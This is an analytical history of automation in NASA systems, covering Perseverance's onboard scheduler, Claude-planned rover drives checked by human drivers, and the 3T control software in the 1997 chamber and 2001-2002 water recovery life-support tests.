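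The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, about once an hour while it is awake, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. Between these revisions, a simpler program checks every second whether it can start the next activity early or has to delay it. The planner makes about 16 schedules in an average sol.

Unlike Remote Agent's planner, this one never backtracks. It places activities one after another and does not move earlier ones if a later one does not fit. The schedule may be worse as a result, but the planner should finish in less than 30 seconds, and its developers proved that it always finishes. They also tried a version that predicted its own running time to make better use of the minutes around each revision, but rejected it because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

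*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by September 25, 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols. These included 11,864 activities, 17.4 kilometers of driving and eight rock cores. No fault had forced operators to return to fixed times; they did so only for solar conjunction, when the sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication.

The planner's benefits are harder to measure. Before it went into service, engineers thought it could reduce energy use by up to 20 percent and finish some science campaigns in 25 percent fewer days. Chien later reported that the rover had completed 96 percent of the optional activities over more than 300 sols, which added about 7.7 percent to the work that operators had directly requested. These figures came from an informal analysis and don't measure energy use or campaign length, so they neither confirm nor refute the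 forecast.

With the planner, operators no longer have to predict the exact schedule, but they do have to guard against a new kind of mistake. When activities had fixed times, a slow one could not delay a later one. Now a delay can pass from one activity to the next until a drive misses its latest start time. Operators prevent this by setting a time at which the rover must cut off the earlier activity.

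Engineers can find out afterward why the planner made a particular choice by running the same scheduling code on Earth and examining each step of the calculation. They start the code from the conditions the rover recorded, which avoids the kind of mismatch that made the ground copy of Remote Agent's planner misleading.

### Routes planned by a general-purpose AI model

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance followed routes that an AI model had planned on Earth. JPL used Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that can interpret images and text. According to NASA, the model used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then laid out a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 meters on the second.

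According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then built the route from ten-meter segments, critiqued its work, revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language rover drivers use.

Before the commands went to Mars, engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin," a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure that the commands would work with the flight software and that the rover would stay clear of hazards. The rover drivers also reviewed the route and made small changes. They adjusted it in one narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which the model had not been given, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did.

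NASA's announcement says AI planned the route "without the input of human route planners," which may be true of the first version but not of the one the rover followed. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the demonstration look good, which makes its admission about the ripples more credible. Anthropic also repeats the engineers' estimate that the method would halve route-planning time. Two short drives are little evidence for that, particularly since people still had to prepare the data and check the result.

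The demonstration automated part of the drivers' own work and gave Perseverance no more freedom on Mars. AutoNav did the same job as on other drives, and people could have rejected the route before sending it. A mistake in the waypoints could have done harm only if the simulation, the drivers and the rover's obstacle avoidance had all failed to catch it. The sand ripples show why the human review mattered, since a driver can notice that another picture gives a better view than the terrain data the simulation uses.

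### Evidence, cheap failures and necessity

Signal delay made some automatic driving useful on Mars, but it doesn't explain why Perseverance does so much more of it than Curiosity, since both rovers face the same delay. Perseverance had a faster computer for the task and a mission that needed long drives. Its onboard planner was even less necessary, because the rover had worked for two and a half years without it.

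A shortage of money and staff is a more convincing kind of necessity. On EO-1, automation lowered the cost of keeping an old satellite in use. At JPL, 25 members of Perseverance's robotics team left between September 2024 and December 2025, a reduction that Maimone and colleagues put at 53.2 percent. Because of budget cuts, the project could replace only 40 percent of the lost staff. The onboard planner was already in service, so the losses did not lead to its adoption, but they do make it harder for the mission to go back to doing everything by hand.

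At the start, it mattered more that failures did little harm. A mistake by AEGIS can waste an observation, and AutoNav can usually stop the rover and wait. EO-1 had finished its main mission and had about five contacts with the ground each day, so operators could step in within hours. The pattern continues in JPL's newer work. A demonstration called FAME, which first flew in the fall of 2024, is meant to involve up to 50 spacecraft and other assets over three years. It includes satellites that analyze their own data and use the results to direct their next observation or alert others. In early 2025, Reich and Chien also listed two projects for small lunar rovers, MoonRanger and CADRE, as due to fly that year.

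Perseverance's planner fits this explanation less well. It controls heating, sleep and battery use on one of NASA's most valuable spacecraft, and a serious mistake could leave the rover cold or short of power. Evidence from testing mattered more in this case. The testers had about 500 sols of real plans from Mars, and records of how long activities had taken and how temperatures had changed. They converted old plans into the new format and also tested each ability separately, because whole scenarios like those used for EO-1 could not cover the greater variety of conditions on Mars. The team then tried the planner on the rover three times between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff took a course on it before it went into service. If it had failed, they could have gone back to scheduling activities at fixed times.

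Reich and Chien note that random simulations would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. The team dropped the simulations because it had real data. Waiting until a mission is under way to introduce the software gives engineers better evidence and managers a working method to fall back on. The drawback is that the mission does without the software in the meantime, which for Perseverance meant more than two years of unused time and energy.

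Perseverance's managers trust the planner and AutoNav but are still cautious about changing the code. In August 2025, they allowed a new version of the driving software onto the rover before engineers had finished testing it, but kept the untested features switched off. Engineers sent Curiosity 13 small patches in its first ten years, about one every nine months, but had sent Perseverance only two by the end of 2025, about one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues explain that the project takes fewer risks with Perseverance's software because the rover must still be working when a future lander comes to collect its samples.

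## The 91-day chamber test of 1997: controlling air with the 3T architecture

In the fall of 1997, four volunteers lived for 91 days in a sealed chamber at Johnson Space Center. For most of that time, a program built on the 3T architecture moved oxygen and carbon dioxide among the crew, a wheat crop, an incinerator and several tanks. Engineers could walk over to the equipment, so they could correct a mistake much sooner than a team operating a probe or a rover, but the equipment controlled the air the crew was breathing.

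### From one person to four

The 91-day test was the last of four in the Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project. The series began in 1995 with one person for 15 days and continued with crews of four for 30, 60 and 91 days, according to Barta (2016), in *The Lunar Mars Life Support Test Project*. The volunteers were scientists and engineers instead of astronauts. Packham, who commanded the final crew, writes in *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project* that one benefit of this choice was that the volunteers learned how to design better life-support equipment by living with it.

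In the 1995 test, one man breathed oxygen from about 22,000 wheat plants in an adjoining compartment. Barta describes three ways of keeping the air in balance. For six days the wheat grew under full light and absorbed more carbon dioxide than the man exhaled, so machines added carbon dioxide and removed the surplus oxygen. For the next six days, a controller adjusted the brightness of the lamps to hold the carbon dioxide steady. For the last three days, the lamps stayed at a middle setting with no automated control, and the wheat could absorb only as much carbon dioxide as the man supplied.

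The last two methods balanced the carbon dioxide, but the oxygen slowly fell, probably because people usually consume slightly more oxygen by volume than they exhale as carbon dioxide, while plants exchange the two gases in roughly equal volumes. A controller therefore can't keep both gases balanced by managing only one.

The 3T developers had only a small part in that first test. Their software monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and issued warnings, according to *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* by Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery. The 30-day and 60-day tests used machines to recycle air and water and had no crop.

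For the 91-day test, engineers connected the wheat chamber to a larger chamber, six meters across, where the crew of four lived. The wheat produced enough oxygen for one person, and machines recycled the air for the other three. Engineers planted the wheat in four stages so that it wouldn't all ripen at once, which would have made its oxygen output collapse. During parts of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days.

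### Where the gases had to go

The wheat needed carbon dioxide, which could come from the crew's exhaled air, the incinerator's exhaust or a pressurized bottle. The oxygen the wheat produced went into storage and then to the crew or the incinerator. According to Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues (2002) in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, the software kept both gases at the levels the wheat needed, chose the best available source of carbon dioxide, stored and distributed the oxygen, and rearranged the gas flows for harvests and incinerations.

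The incinerator used oxygen much faster than people do, so the software had to save up oxygen before each burn. The incinerator also drew its air from an airlock and released its exhaust there, and engineers needed the same airlock to germinate seeds, plant and harvest. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso point out in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution* that the living quarters could not simply take any surplus oxygen, because too much is a fire hazard and too little harms the people inside.

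Errors in the flows built up slowly because a chamber holds a lot of air compared with what its occupants consume. Dowell and Chen warned in *Requirements for Planners for High-level Monitoring and Control*, a paper written before the test, that some control actions could take more than an hour to change the oxygen level in the crew's chamber appreciably. One person uses about 26 liters of oxygen an hour on average. The two compartments of the 1995 test together held about 46 cubic meters of air, so one person would have taken about 18 hours to lower the oxygen level by one percentage point, even if the wheat had produced no oxygen.

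This slowness gave people time to respond, but it also hid mistakes. If the software opened the wrong valve at noon, the oxygen reading might still look normal at 1 p.m. A controller that increased the flow every time the reading failed to rise would eventually add far too much.

### Skills, sequencer and planner

Researchers originally designed 3T for robots. Its three layers run at the same time, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

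The bottom layer consists of control skills, small routines that operate the hardware. A skill typically works in a closed loop, measuring a condition, comparing it with a target value called a setpoint, adjusting the equipment and measuring again. Other skills only monitor for events. The wheat chamber had more than 200 channels of data. Dowell and Chen explain that the event skills passed on only significant changes, so the layer above did not have to process every reading.

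The middle layer, the sequencer, picked procedures to suit the conditions. For each task, engineers wrote one or more methods, specified when each applied, and defined a test for whether the task had succeeded. To supply the wheat with carbon dioxide, for example, the sequencer might use one method when carbon dioxide from the crew was available and another when only bottled gas was. It expanded the chosen method into steps, activated the necessary skills and waited for events to confirm that they had worked.

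Conditions also determined whether a reading was alarming. A high carbon dioxide level was normal during or just after an incineration, but at other times it could mean something was wrong. *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (1998) reports that engineers tested the sequencer against a simulation that included the chambers, tanks, pumps and incinerator.

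The top layer, the planner, worked over the longest time horizon. It divided the oxygen between the crew and the incinerator and scheduled the use of the airlock. MITRE, a research organization, had built the planner for battlefield management. Its plans consisted of tasks that the sequencer could already carry out, so the planner did not need to deal with individual valves.

An incineration involved all three layers. The planner scheduled the burn, set aside the oxygen and the airlock time, and changed the gas setpoints in the airlock. The sequencer arranged the flow of oxygen to maintain the new level, and the skills operated the equipment. A person still had to start the incinerator's own software and reconnect its data to the rest of the system. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso found that even this limited job needed a more detailed schedule, with more exact start and stop times,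 than the planner could produce.

3T's planner and sequencer were much like Remote Agent's planner and Executive. But Remote Agent's Livingstone searched a model of the hardware for repairs, while 3T relied on recovery procedures that engineers had written by hand. In *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001) acknowledge that the software, which performed well in routine operation, failed in situations that nobody had coded for. Programmers and life-support experts then had to add the missing knowledge at considerable expense.

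### Cognizant failure

Each layer of 3T must detect when it is failing and report the failure to the layer above. The developers called this rule cognizant failure and credited it to a 1998 chapter by Erann Gat of the Remote Agent team.

Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery explain how the rule works at each level. A skill that can no longer maintain its required condition notifies the sequencer. The sequencer tries another method and, if none works, puts the equipment in a safe state. The planner can then make a new plan that accounts for the failure. Without these reports, the planner might schedule an incineration even though a stuck valve had kept the oxygen tank empty.

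Slow changes in the air make the rule harder to apply. The sequencer treats a task as failed if the expected event doesn't occur within a time limit. If engineers set the limit too short, the sequencer abandons a method that was working, but if they set it too long, a real failure may continue for an hour before any layer reports it. Measurements of the equipment, such as valve position, can reveal some failures sooner than measurements of the air.

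A layer also cannot report a failure it has no way to detect. Remote Agent's deadlock in 1999 went unreported for this reason. In the 91-day test, the crew lived with constant machine noise, and Packham recalls that they often heard trouble in a pump or motor long before the control systems registered any effect.

Barta reports that the wheat also failed because the first plants absorbed too much potassium and phosphorus, which left later plants short of nutrients and vulnerable to a fungal infection. The gas software could adjust the carbon dioxide supply, but people had to plant extra wheat and rebalance the nutrients by hand to fix this problem.

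### Taking over one layer or one gas

The developers designed the system so that a person could replace any one layer while the others kept working.

| Layer | Its job in the 91-day test | What a person could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Allocate oxygen and airlock time | Choose the control strategy |
| Sequencer | Select and order the steps for moving gas | Select and order the steps |
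| Control skills | Operate the equipment and maintain setpoints | Command the equipment step by step |

This helped the engineers introduce the automation gradually. According to Dorais and colleagues, the engineers installed the skills first and then added the layers above. At each stage, people could do the work of the missing layers, so the engineers could gain experience with the skills before they had to trust the sequencer or planner. Remote Agent's developers had planned a similar progression, but they couldn't follow it once the project skipped the 12-hour run.

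An engineer could also take over control of just one gas. To try a new way of moving oxygen, the engineer suspended automatic oxygen control, rerouted the gas by hand, and then returned control to the software. Carbon dioxide control could stay automatic throughout. The engineers needed this option because nobody had run a biological air system under automatic control for so long, and they were still tuning the control strategies during the test. Schreckenghost and colleagues write that a suspension could cover anything from a single procedure to a whole subsystem. Safety was another reason for suspending control, since the software must not inject carbon dioxide while people are working in the wheat chamber.

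The engineer's commands went through the same software that normally controlled the gases, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. The software kept monitoring the chambers and could still detect conditions that called for a warning. When the engineer handed back control, its data included any change that its sensors had measured. This partly solved the handover problem in traded control and avoided the kind of confusion that direct commands from operators caused on EO-1.

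A rule against overwriting human commands keeps software from interfering with experiments and repairs, but also from correcting human mistakes. If an engineer left a valve in the wrong position, the software could raise an alarm, but someone had to correct the valve or restore automatic control.

The developers' reports differ on how easily the software handled maintenance. Dorais and colleagues write that it adapted automatically when someone removed a sensor for calibration or repair. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian write that routine recalibration meant stopping the software, changing its parameters by hand and restarting it. Both could be true if the software could work without the sensor for a while but needed a restart to use the new calibration values.

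The software also requested laboratory results from the test engineers when the system had no suitable sensor for a measurement. The engineers therefore supplied data to the controller as well as supervising it, and the arrangement worked only if someone was there to respond.

### What the 73 days showed

Engineers had run the earlier tests with conventional control software, which needed constant watching and frequent manual adjustment. *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 1998) describes the desired alternative as "management by exception," in which people leave routine control to the software and step in for anomalies and novel situations.

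The 3T software ran around the clock from October 6 to December 19, 1997. Dorais and colleagues report a total of 73 days, slightly fewer than the dates imply. The gas-transfer system typically required six to eight hours of shift work a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each harvest. In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support console.

With an incineration every four days and a harvest every 16 to 20 days, the new total comes to roughly 18 to 20 hours a week, compared with at least 112 before. More than half of that time went to incinerations, the part that still required a person to start software and reconnect data. Without incinerations, the total would have been under ten hours a week.

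The reduction is impressive, but the earlier figure covers work at the life-support console, while the later one covers only gas transfer, and the equipment differed from test to test. Part of the reduction may therefore come from counting fewer duties. The weekly figure may also leave out work that the automation created or failed to remove. For example, Schreckenghost and colleagues mention that someone had to copy data logs to a central computer by hand three times a week.

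Throughout the test, engineers staffed the control room 24 hours a day for the rest of the life-support equipment, and the gas software sounded its alarms there. The crew repaired equipment at all hours, sometimes after being woken up. When the whole space center lost power and the backup generators failed to start, people inside and outside the chamber put the systems in a safe condition before the power returned. As a last resort, the crew could also leave through the airlock, an escape that a crew on Mars would not have.

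The test is therefore good evidence that routine gas control no longer needed a person watching it continuously. It is much weaker evidence that the system could have run safely with nobody nearby, because the staff may have noticed or fixed problems the software would have missed.

The developers wanted engineers to eventually supervise from their offices, but they thought the test organization would not quickly accept such a radical change. They decided to prove first that the automation could save work. During the 91-day test, the rules allowed engineers to monitor and control the system only from the control room. The engineers responsible for the gas software interrupted their other work to check on it there three or four times a day.

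## The water recovery test of 2001 and 2002: running life support unattended

After the 91-day test, the 3T developers still didn't know whether an organization would leave their software running overnight with nobody in the room. They found out using a system that turned wastewater into drinking water. No crew depended on the water, so a failure could ruin equipment and weeks of work but not endanger anyone.

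The test was meant to show that the system could produce drinkable water for at least six months (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003, *Integrated Water Recovery System Test*). NASA wanted a lighter alternative to the equipment planned for the International Space Station, which needed about 3,000 pounds of filters and other supplies a year. Bonasso and colleagues report that the new system was projected to need 250 pounds and use half the power.

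### Four subsystems with more than 200 sensors and actuators

Volunteers supplied urine and wastewater from showers and hand washing. Staff added a solution that imitated the moisture people breathe out. Four subsystems then cleaned the mixture.

| Subsystem | What it removed | How it worked | Reasons for an automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological water processor | Organic compounds and ammonia | Bacteria consumed them in a packed bed and eight long coils of tubing | Abnormal pressure |
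| Reverse osmosis | Inorganic compounds | Pumps forced the water through membranes at high pressure | Too much or too little pressure, impure output |
| Air evaporation | Salts in the brine left by reverse osmosis | Hot air evaporated water from a wick, and a cooler condensed it | Overheating, loss of coolant |
| Post-processing | Remaining traces | Ion exchange beds and ultraviolet lamps | Overheating lamps, exhausted beds |

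Together they had more than 200 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). In earlier tests the developers had to connect 3T to existing equipment. This time they helped choose the hardware, though they did not always get what they wanted. At one planning meeting, the manager chose cheap pumps that gave no reading of their speed, so the software had to infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump was running. This took three to five minutes, a delay the water engineers thought was acceptable.

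Each subsystem had its own control skills and mostly reacted to the water that reached it. If the reverse osmosis unit shut down, for example, the post-processor used water from the evaporator until that ran out, then went into standby. The evaporator received no new brine and also went into standby. Upstream, water collected in the tank between the biological processor and the stopped unit, so the feed pump slowed and eventually stopped. Because the subsystems could coordinate in this way without a central program, the developers did not use 3T's planner at first, and the test engineers made most of the high-level decisions.

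### How the water team lost and regained trust

The bacteria took one to two months to form working colonies and could go only five or six hours without circulating feed water. The team allowed for the slow start by beginning in April 2000 with just the biological processor and the reverse osmosis unit.

That spring, a power supply began to fail in the computer rack that controlled the biological processor. The rack's processors would reset, dropping the pump speeds to zero. When this happened after the last evening check, at around 11 p.m., staff found the colonies dead in the morning. Replacing the first colonies they lost took two weeks. The water team assigned people to watch the system around the clock, but nobody could tell why the processors had reset, and the restarted software would run for days before the next reset.

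After resets became more frequent over one weekend, the team took both subsystems off automatic control and ran the pumps at fixed settings. The team had concluded, reasonably at the time, that the water equipment was far less likely to fail than the controls. The bacteria died, and the fault turned out to be in a power supply rather than in 3T's code.

Replacing the power supply did not immediately restore the team's trust. The team waited two weeks before returning the subsystems to automatic control, and still kept people on watch. It ended the shifts about two weeks later, only after the software detected a failed pump in the biological processor. One detected failure is little evidence compared with the long record of use that Freed and colleagues recommend, but it gave the water team a reason to prefer the software to fixed pump settings, which could not respond to a failure.

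The developers had set a goal of 95 percent unattended operation early on, partly to get the water team thinking about the idea. All four subsystems went into the test in January 2001. For the first two weeks, the manager let the developers monitor the system remotely during the working week but required a member of the test team to be on site overnight and on weekends. At the end of the month, she allowed fully unattended operation, which ran from February 2001 until April 15, 2002.

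The control engineers still had to be on call, so they set up a duty roster. The engineer on duty checked the system about every six hours, including on weekends, over a dial-up connection or through a web page. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that each engineer was on duty for a week at a time and went to the laboratory when a problem required it. For security reasons, the developers had not provided a way to send commands from outside the laboratory, so the engineer had to go there even to restart a subsystem.

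### Commands at three levels and an override that expired

The test engineers were given the same controls that the developers used to test their own code. An engineer could operate a single valve or pump, run a whole procedure such as purging brine from the reverse osmosis unit, or start and stop automatic control of an entire subsystem. The engineers needed these controls most while building the system and during the first three months of 2001.

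They could also tell a subsystem that a neighboring one was out of service. For example, the evaporator's wick lasted about 45 days, and while staff replaced it, the reverse osmosis unit sent its brine to an overflow tank and kept working.

Midway through the test, the engineers had to start purging individual tubes in the biological processor by hand. Purging often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. They could have turned off the controller during the work, but that would also have removed its other protections. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues add in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* that turning off the controller complicates the return to full automatic control.

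The developers instead changed the one procedure that was getting in the way:

1. Before purging a tube, an engineer clicked "Purge By Staff" on the main display.
2. The software set a flag in its memory and started a 20-minute timer.
3. If the pressure fell too low while the flag was set, the shutdown procedure gave its usual warning but took no action.
4. After 20 minutes, the timer removed the flag, and low pressure would again cause a shutdown.

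The engineers therefore did not have to remember to restore the protection, whereas in the 91-day test manual control lasted until someone handed control back. The timer could expire during a long purge and allow an unwanted shutdown, but that would usually do less harm than leaving the protection off all night. A real loss of pressure during those 20 minutes would produce only a warning, but this risk was acceptable because the engineer doing the purge was already at the equipment.

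Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues later made this approach a general requirement in *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (2005). They wanted operators to be able to override the controls at any level while the software kept managing everything the override did not affect.

### Failures after the last check of the night

About every six weeks, a random faulty packet of data stopped the sequencer, the middle layer of 3T. Its unread messages then piled up in the program that passed data between the parts of the system. After about an hour, that program crashed, which also stopped the control skills. The pumps and valves kept their last settings because there was no software to change them.

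Two of these failures ruined equipment or put it out of service:

- In one, the pump that emptied the evaporator's water tank happened to be on. It pumped the tank dry and then pushed air into the ion exchange beds, which staff had to repack by hand.
- In the other, the biological processor's feed pump happened to be running slowly. The reverse osmosis unit emptied the tank between them and drew air into its membranes at high pressure, which made them useless.

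According to Bonasso and colleagues, the packet failures "inevitably" came between the 11 p.m. check and the arrival of the laboratory staff about six hours later. If the failures had happened at random times, only about a quarter should have fallen in those hours. The developers may have remembered the night failures better because nobody was there to limit the damage.

The remedy was a watchdog timer in each subsystem's control skills. If the skills received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, they put their subsystem into a safe state. The evaporator turned off its heaters and the pump on its water tank. The biological processor isolated itself, turned off the pumps that moved water in and out, and sent a message to the engineers' displays that it had lost contact with the sequencer. The timers had time to act because the skills would keep running for most of an hour before crashing.

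A spacecraft's command-loss timer works in much the same way. Both timers detect silence, so they can miss a program that is stuck but still sending messages, as Remote Agent was during its deadlock in 1999.

The developers added the watchdog timers soon after the team restarted the test in March 2001, so the system had run unattended for some weeks without them. They protected the equipment from network failures for the rest of the test.

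The laboratory lost power five or six times, and the timers could not keep the system running through a power failure. The pumps stopped and the valves stayed where they were. By then, the staff had learned to revive the bacteria even if the power failed just after the last check of the night. Hardware failures halted the system about 25 more times. To make restarts faster, the developers had the sequencer record the state of the whole system every 30 seconds. It could then determine, for example, that the reverse osmosis unit had stopped 20 minutes into a phase, check the valves and pumps, and continue from that point.

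### Problems that took months to appear

3T was first used to control robots that ran for only a few hours at a time. Over the year of the water recovery test, pressure sensors, flow meters and a blower slowly deteriorated, and the developers had to replace almost every computer in the control system. They also found memory leaks in all the software they had written for the laboratory. A program with a memory leak fails to release small amounts of memory, which may cause no trouble until the program has run for weeks.

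Gradual wear was hard to recognize because the symptoms came and went. A device might take several seconds longer to start than it had when new, and the software treated the delay as a failure. The developers needed about six months to learn the equipment well enough to tell hardware problems from software problems more easily.

Finding the right settings could also take a long time. At first the software cleaned the reverse osmosis membranes every eight cycles, or about every 36 hours. The water became less pure toward the end of that period, and the team took more than a week and a half to work out that the software should clean them every four cycles. The data logs were little help because they recorded readings only every five minutes, and a cleaning took no more than four minutes. The developers added a detector that used readings taken every 15 seconds and marked each cleaning in the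 log.

The developers could make many such changes while the system was running. The sequencer looked up a procedure in a library each time it needed one, so a revised version took effect at its next use. Recalibrating a sensor required restarting only that subsystem's software, which took a few seconds. This flexibility was useful in an experiment, but trying new code on an unwatched system was risky. The developers first tested new procedures on simulations, and after the first month they discussed every change with the water team at a weekly meeting.

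### The scheduler the biologists requested

The bacteria grew in a film inside the eight coils of tubing. As the film thickened, it narrowed the tubes and raised the pressure. If one tube clogged, more water went through the others and could tear healthy film from their walls. Staff prevented this by blowing air through each tube at the maximum rate for several minutes to strip off some of the film.

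The film needed stripping more and more often, and eventually staff had to come in at night and on weekends to do it. Sometimes they forgot or came late, and a tube clogged. About halfway through the test, the engineer in charge of the biological processor asked whether 3T's top layer could take over the job.

The developers wrote a scheduler that checked the pressure in every tube once an hour. It ranked the tubes by how their pressure compared with a maximum the staff had set and by how long ago they had last been cleaned. The sequencer then raised the airflow, as the staff had done by hand. Toward the end of the test, the software was cleaning one tube an hour, day and night.

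Bonasso and colleagues call this their "best AI win" and believe the team could not have kept the biological processor working through the second half of the test without it, though they admit that it was a simple scheduling problem. The request is better evidence of trust than of advanced planning, because a biologist who had seen the controls fail in 2000 would have had good reason not to give them more to do. If the engineer was new to the project, the request is weaker evidence that opinions had changed, but it still came from outside the group that built the software.

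The scheduler compensated for a weakness in the reactor. *Membrane Bioreactor for the Treatment of Simulated Wastewater*, a paper on finding a replacement, lists low ammonia conversion and high maintenance among the tubular design's problems. In a few tubes, automatic cleaning with air alone eventually failed to lower the pressure, and staff had to help by cleaning a filter and opening valves by hand.

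### 6,684 hours out of 6,768

The developers report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of the test's 6,768 hours, or 98.75 percent, with about six hours of downtime a month. The monthly downtime figure does not match the others. The remaining 84 hours, spread over 282 days (a little over nine months), come to about nine hours a month, and 98.75 percent implies the same monthly downtime for a test of any length.

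A period of 282 days fits the time from the restart in March 2001 to the end of the main test on December 25. The developers may have calculated six hours a month by dividing the 84 hours of downtime by the roughly 14 months of unattended operation, but those two figures would cover different periods. Schreckenghost and colleagues apply the same 98.75 percent to yet another period, the year from spring 2001 to spring 2002. Nine hours of downtime a month is still a good result for experimental equipment.

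The developers' definition of downtime is less clear. If the 84 hours included all of the roughly 30 hardware and power failures, the average stoppage would have lasted less than three hours. That seems short, given that a failure at night could go unnoticed for about six hours. The 84 hours may cover only the time when the control software itself was down.

The "unattended" figure is best understood as the share of the time that the software ran without needing someone to watch it. Staff still had to be there at times, and came in at night to clean the tubes during the same months.

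### How much credit the software deserves

Bonasso and colleagues call the software they built "a resounding success of applied AI." Their account is still fairly credible because they describe the dead bacteria, the ruined membranes and the memory leaks in detail. But nobody ran the same equipment for a year with simpler controls, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to 3T.

Johnson's next test of a biological water system offers a rough comparison. *Results of the Alternative Water Processor Test* (Meyer, Pensinger and colleagues, 2016) describes a control system built with LabVIEW, a commercial program for collecting data and operating equipment. Operators controlled the pumps and gas supply manually, although the system could switch to a backup gas supply automatically. In 2013 and 2014, its four bioreactors ran for 283 consecutive days, almost exactly as long as the period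 the 98.75 percent figure covers, so a biological processor can run for months without 3T. The high-pressure reverse osmosis equipment, however, ran only during working hours, on 30 separate days, whereas 3T had run such equipment day and night in 2001. The comparison is not conclusive because the two systems had different designs and goals, but it suggests that 3T made the most difference where a mistake could quickly damage the equipment.

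Some NASA engineers doubted that life support needed such software. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) summarizes a 2003 paper in which Jones and Richard Boulanger argued that simple, low-level controls were adequate and that advanced ones added complexity without clearly improving reliability. The night failures support their argument, because a fault in an upper layer brought down the skills below it and the fix was a simple timer in the lowest layer. But separate low-level controllers would not have cleaned the tubes on a changing schedule unless someone had added that ability. Jones acknowledges that automated planning and scheduling saved operators time in ground tests.

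The developers continued to use 3T. By 2007, according to Jones, they had redesigned it to run on small controllers built into the equipment, with spares that could take over after a failure. This would have helped with a fault like the one in the spring of 2000. In *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing*, Bonasso describes using it to run a wastewater distiller in a year-long test, with people able to take over all or part of the system. Jones wrote in 2019 that the space station's life-support equipment still used conventional low-level controllers, largely because NASA had only one such system in operation and little money to redesign it.

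A mission far from Earth would also be harder than the water test. Boulanger and Overland (2004) objected in *Control System Architectures, Technologies, and Concepts* that earlier life-support tests had succeeded only in carefully monitored and controlled environments. The water test partly answered this objection, because the system ran for hours at a time with nobody watching. But the team could get new membranes when air ruined the old ones, and could take two weeks to grow more bacteria when they died. A crew that relied on the system for drinking water would need spare parts and enough stored water to last through the repair.

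## Keeping absent supervisors informed about life support

When the water recovery test ended in April 2002, engineers at Johnson Space Center could check on life support from their offices and homes, but they had to remember to do it. Schreckenghost and colleagues warned that year that automation had made part of the engineers' job harder. People who no longer run a system every day may lose track of its condition and, for lack of practice, their skill at handling failures. They still have to handle the failures that the software can't, so they may face an unfamiliar breakdown after days without looking closely at the equipment.

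Frequent alerts would keep engineers informed but disrupt their other work. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, write that interruptions make it harder to concentrate, but that people often need them to supervise automation running in the background. The 3T developers tried to limit the interruptions to the people who needed them, using software called the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI) system.

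### An assistant for each engineer

DCI gave each engineer a personal program called Ariel, which tracked its user's role, location, schedule and login status. According to Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues in *Helping Humans*, Ariel ran separately from 3T to avoid slowing time-critical control tasks.

The engineers had three roles. The Prime engineer responded first to any problem, the Backup took over if the Prime could not, and the Coordinator knew the equipment best and oversaw the other two. Engineers rotated weekly between Prime and Backup, as on the earlier duty roster. When an engineer's role changed, Ariel loaded the notification rules for the new role.

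Ariel estimated its user's location mainly from computer logins. The prototype also used satellite positioning, which did not work indoors. As the last known position grew older, Ariel widened its estimate from the engineer's office to the space center and then to Houston. Ariel notified users on screen if they were online and by pager if they were not. An engineer who walked away without logging out would still count as online until the session expired, so a notice might appear on a screen that nobody was watching.

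### One alarm, from detection to repair

The most serious failure DCI could detect was a loss of communication in the control system. This failure suspended the control software until someone went to the laboratory and reset it. Martin and colleagues demonstrated the prototype with this failure. *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, 2005) describes the rules for the notices.

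A program called the Event Detection Assistant monitored data from 3T and the equipment. When it found a pattern that indicated a failure, it sent every engineer's Ariel a message that included the time, a description, and ratings for importance and urgency. Each Ariel checked the message against its own rules. A rule had a condition, such as "the message concerns communications," and a directive for how to present the notice.

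| Setting in the directive | Options |
|---|---|
| How long the notice can wait | Present it immediately, present it when the user is available, or store it for later reading |
| How strongly to draw attention | Interrupt the user, make the user aware without distraction, or add no emphasis |
| Medium | DCI's screen, a queue for the next login, e-mail, a pager |

If several rules matched, Ariel applied the most urgent settings and used every medium that any of the rules specified. In the demonstration, the Prime was offline and received a page. The Backup's Ariel only logged the failure, so the Backup could keep working.

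Meanwhile, a planning program added the repair to the Prime's schedule, and Ariel prompted him to acknowledge it. He didn't reply, so Ariel prompted him again, more urgently. When he still didn't reply, Ariel reported that the task had failed, and the planner gave it to the Backup. She accepted it on her screen, traveled to the laboratory, read a summary of the failure and fixed it. Ariel then notified her that the water system was back to normal. When the Prime next logged in, he could read how his colleagues had handled the problem.

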